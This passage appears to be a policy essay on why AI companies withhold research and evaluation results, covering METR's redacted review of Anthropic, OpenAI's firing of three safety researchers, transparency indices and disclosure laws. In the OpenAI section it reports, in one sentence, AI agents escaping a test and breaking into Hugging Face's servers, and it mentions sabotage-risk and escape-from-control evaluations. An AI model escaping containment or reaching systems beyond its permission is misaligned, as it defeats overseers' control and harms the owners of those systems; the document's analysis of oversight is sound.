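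One employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than its rivals. The employee said it had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because publication might look like an attack on OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws. If the employee was right, the company was hiding some results to avoid embarrassment or a quarrel, and a six-month limit on other papers would not make those results public.

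### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August to October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers, but could refuse individual requests. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or three times.

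METR controlled the conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

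The main evidence left for readers was a comparison of test scores. In METR's main analysis, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. So the public evidence is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to a very large one, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

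By its own account, Anthropic had both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy. Its chief executive has called for the industry to slow down, and publishing techniques that speed up research would have the opposite effect. But the same techniques are also worth a lot of money. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote back that the material was "highly commercially sensitive" and could also accelerate other developers.

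One way to tell safety reasons for secrecy from commercial ones is to ask who must not see the evidence. If the danger is that rivals will speed up, Anthropic has to keep the evidence from rivals, but not from everyone. In a letter of 4 December, White refused the committee's request and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a good reason not to publish something is no reason to refuse to share it with Parliament in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

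Byrne is right about the principle. A confidential copy would help other developers only if it leaked. Members of Parliament may be worse at keeping technical secrets than METR, but Anthropic could let them read the report in a secure room. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly suggested that the US Congress demand the full version. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting any report.

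Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material describes Anthropic's methods for speeding up its research and how much gives only the size of the speedup. The difference matters because rivals could copy the methods, whereas governments mostly need to know the size of the speedup, which affects how soon they might have to act.

One omission from Anthropic's public risk report in August is easier to judge. The report said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Publishing that admission would not have taught a competitor how to train a model, and leaving it out made the company sound more certain than it was. METR's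 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this criticism, which counts in the company's favour.

### How much an outside evaluator can settle

METR had much better access than a public report alone would give, but it depends on companies to let it in. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier project with several companies, acknowledged that METR's need for good working relationships had influenced the design of the process. The report disclosed redactions that were relevant to its conclusions, but judging relevance was subjective, and it omitted some supporting details without a note.

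An outside reviewer can also see unpublished evidence without judging whether the company should have published it. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage people's work, and could read five passages that the company had removed from the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered a February report that relied heavily on unpublished evidence, but did not assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

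Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that private checks are enough. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books in private because accountants agree on the rules. AI evaluators are still working out theirs, and other researchers can't correct a method if they can't see the evidence behind it. Cotra's argument is a reason to publish as much as possible even when a trusted outsider has read everything.

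### OpenAI's dismissals

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 1 October 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the researchers had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

They published their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote on X that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate an incident in July, when its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job and that OpenAI gave him no more details. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from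 material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety before its short-term interests.

OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

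Both accounts could be partly true. A company that invites evaluators in has to control what they receive, and it can't let each employee decide which secrets to share. OpenAI would have a reason to act against even well-meaning staff if they ignored clear rules. But it has not said what they shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders can't tell whether the information would have helped a rival, exposed a customer or merely embarrassed the company.

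The dismissals may also affect people who weren't involved. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's handling of the case had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. An employee who can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe will probably say less in all of them, so the evaluator will learn less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing the rule and describing the breach in general terms, without revealing the information itself.

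### What companies disclose and what the law requires

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, measures how much AI companies publish. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about how the company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it, with one point for each disclosure. Some companies submit their own answers, and the researchers search public documents for the rest.

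In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, compared with 58 in 2024. The researchers had changed many of the questions and some of the companies, so the fall exaggerates how much more secretive the industry became. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

Companies were especially secretive about their training data, the computing they used, and the effects of their models after release. Safety is a weak reason for much of this secrecy. An estimate of a model's electricity use, for example, would hardly help anyone misuse it. IBM's score on the index shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but IBM sells mainly to firms that want documentation and does not compete to build the most powerful models. The index also gives a point for publishing an answer even if the answer is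 not reassuring.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

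Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why. This is useful because it forces a company to say whether it is protecting a trade secret or the public. The law also protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't specifically protect those who go to an outside nonprofit such as METR.

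The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on confidential disclosure. Signing is voluntary but gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories keep detailed records of how they built a model, which the AI Office can request. For the most powerful models, they also send the office a report on the risks and safeguards. The public may get only a summary without sensitive details. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, while Meta refused.

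### Four tests

Outsiders can't observe a company's motives for secrecy, so they have to infer them from its behavior. The table applies four tests to the main cases.

| Case | Was the reason stated in advance? | Did unflattering results come out? | Did an outsider see the full record? | Was there an end date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2020 paper | No, the objections came after approval | Google tried to stop them | Conference reviewers saw the paper but not Google's internal review | No |
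| GPT-4 report | No, only on release | Yes, including harmful answers | None is publicly known | No |
| AlphaFold 3 | No, only on release | Yes, the paper described the model's errors | No, at least one of *Nature*'s reviewers did not get the code | Yes, and DeepMind met it |
| DeepMind's embargo | Only to staff, until the press reported it | One employee said no | None is publicly known | Yes, six months |
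| METR's assessment | Partly, since both sides agreed on redaction rights | Yes, including criticism of Anthropic's own report | METR saw much of it, but Anthropic could refuse requests | No |

A reason for secrecy is more credible if the company gives it before it knows which results it will want to hide. But a vague rule against publishing "sensitive" work can justify withholding almost anything. A rule works better if it specifies the harm, such as making a particular attack easier, and who decides.

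Looking for unflattering results is a good way to detect secrecy that protects a company's reputation. It is less useful for telling safety reasons from commercial ones, because a company can be candid about its model's faults and still keep a profitable method secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. It also requires outsiders to learn about unpublished results, usually through a leak.

An outsider who has seen the full record provides the strongest evidence, as long as the company can't choose what that person sees or stop them from saying that something important is missing. The AI Office could play this role in Europe because it has legal powers and doesn't need a company's invitation.

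An end date is the easiest of the four to provide. A company protecting a trade secret can often name one, since most secrets in AI lose their value quickly. A company protecting the public may not know when a danger will pass, but it can name a condition for publishing, such as the release of a fix, and a date for reviewing the decision. If the condition is met and the company still refuses to publish, the original reason no longer explains the secrecy.

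Passing these tests makes a company's reason for secrecy more believable, but readers still don't have the evidence. The proposal for NeurIPS handles this well by requiring authors who show less evidence to make weaker claims. The same rule would suit company reports, because a claim that nobody can check is equally uncertain whether the company hid the evidence to protect the public or its profits.
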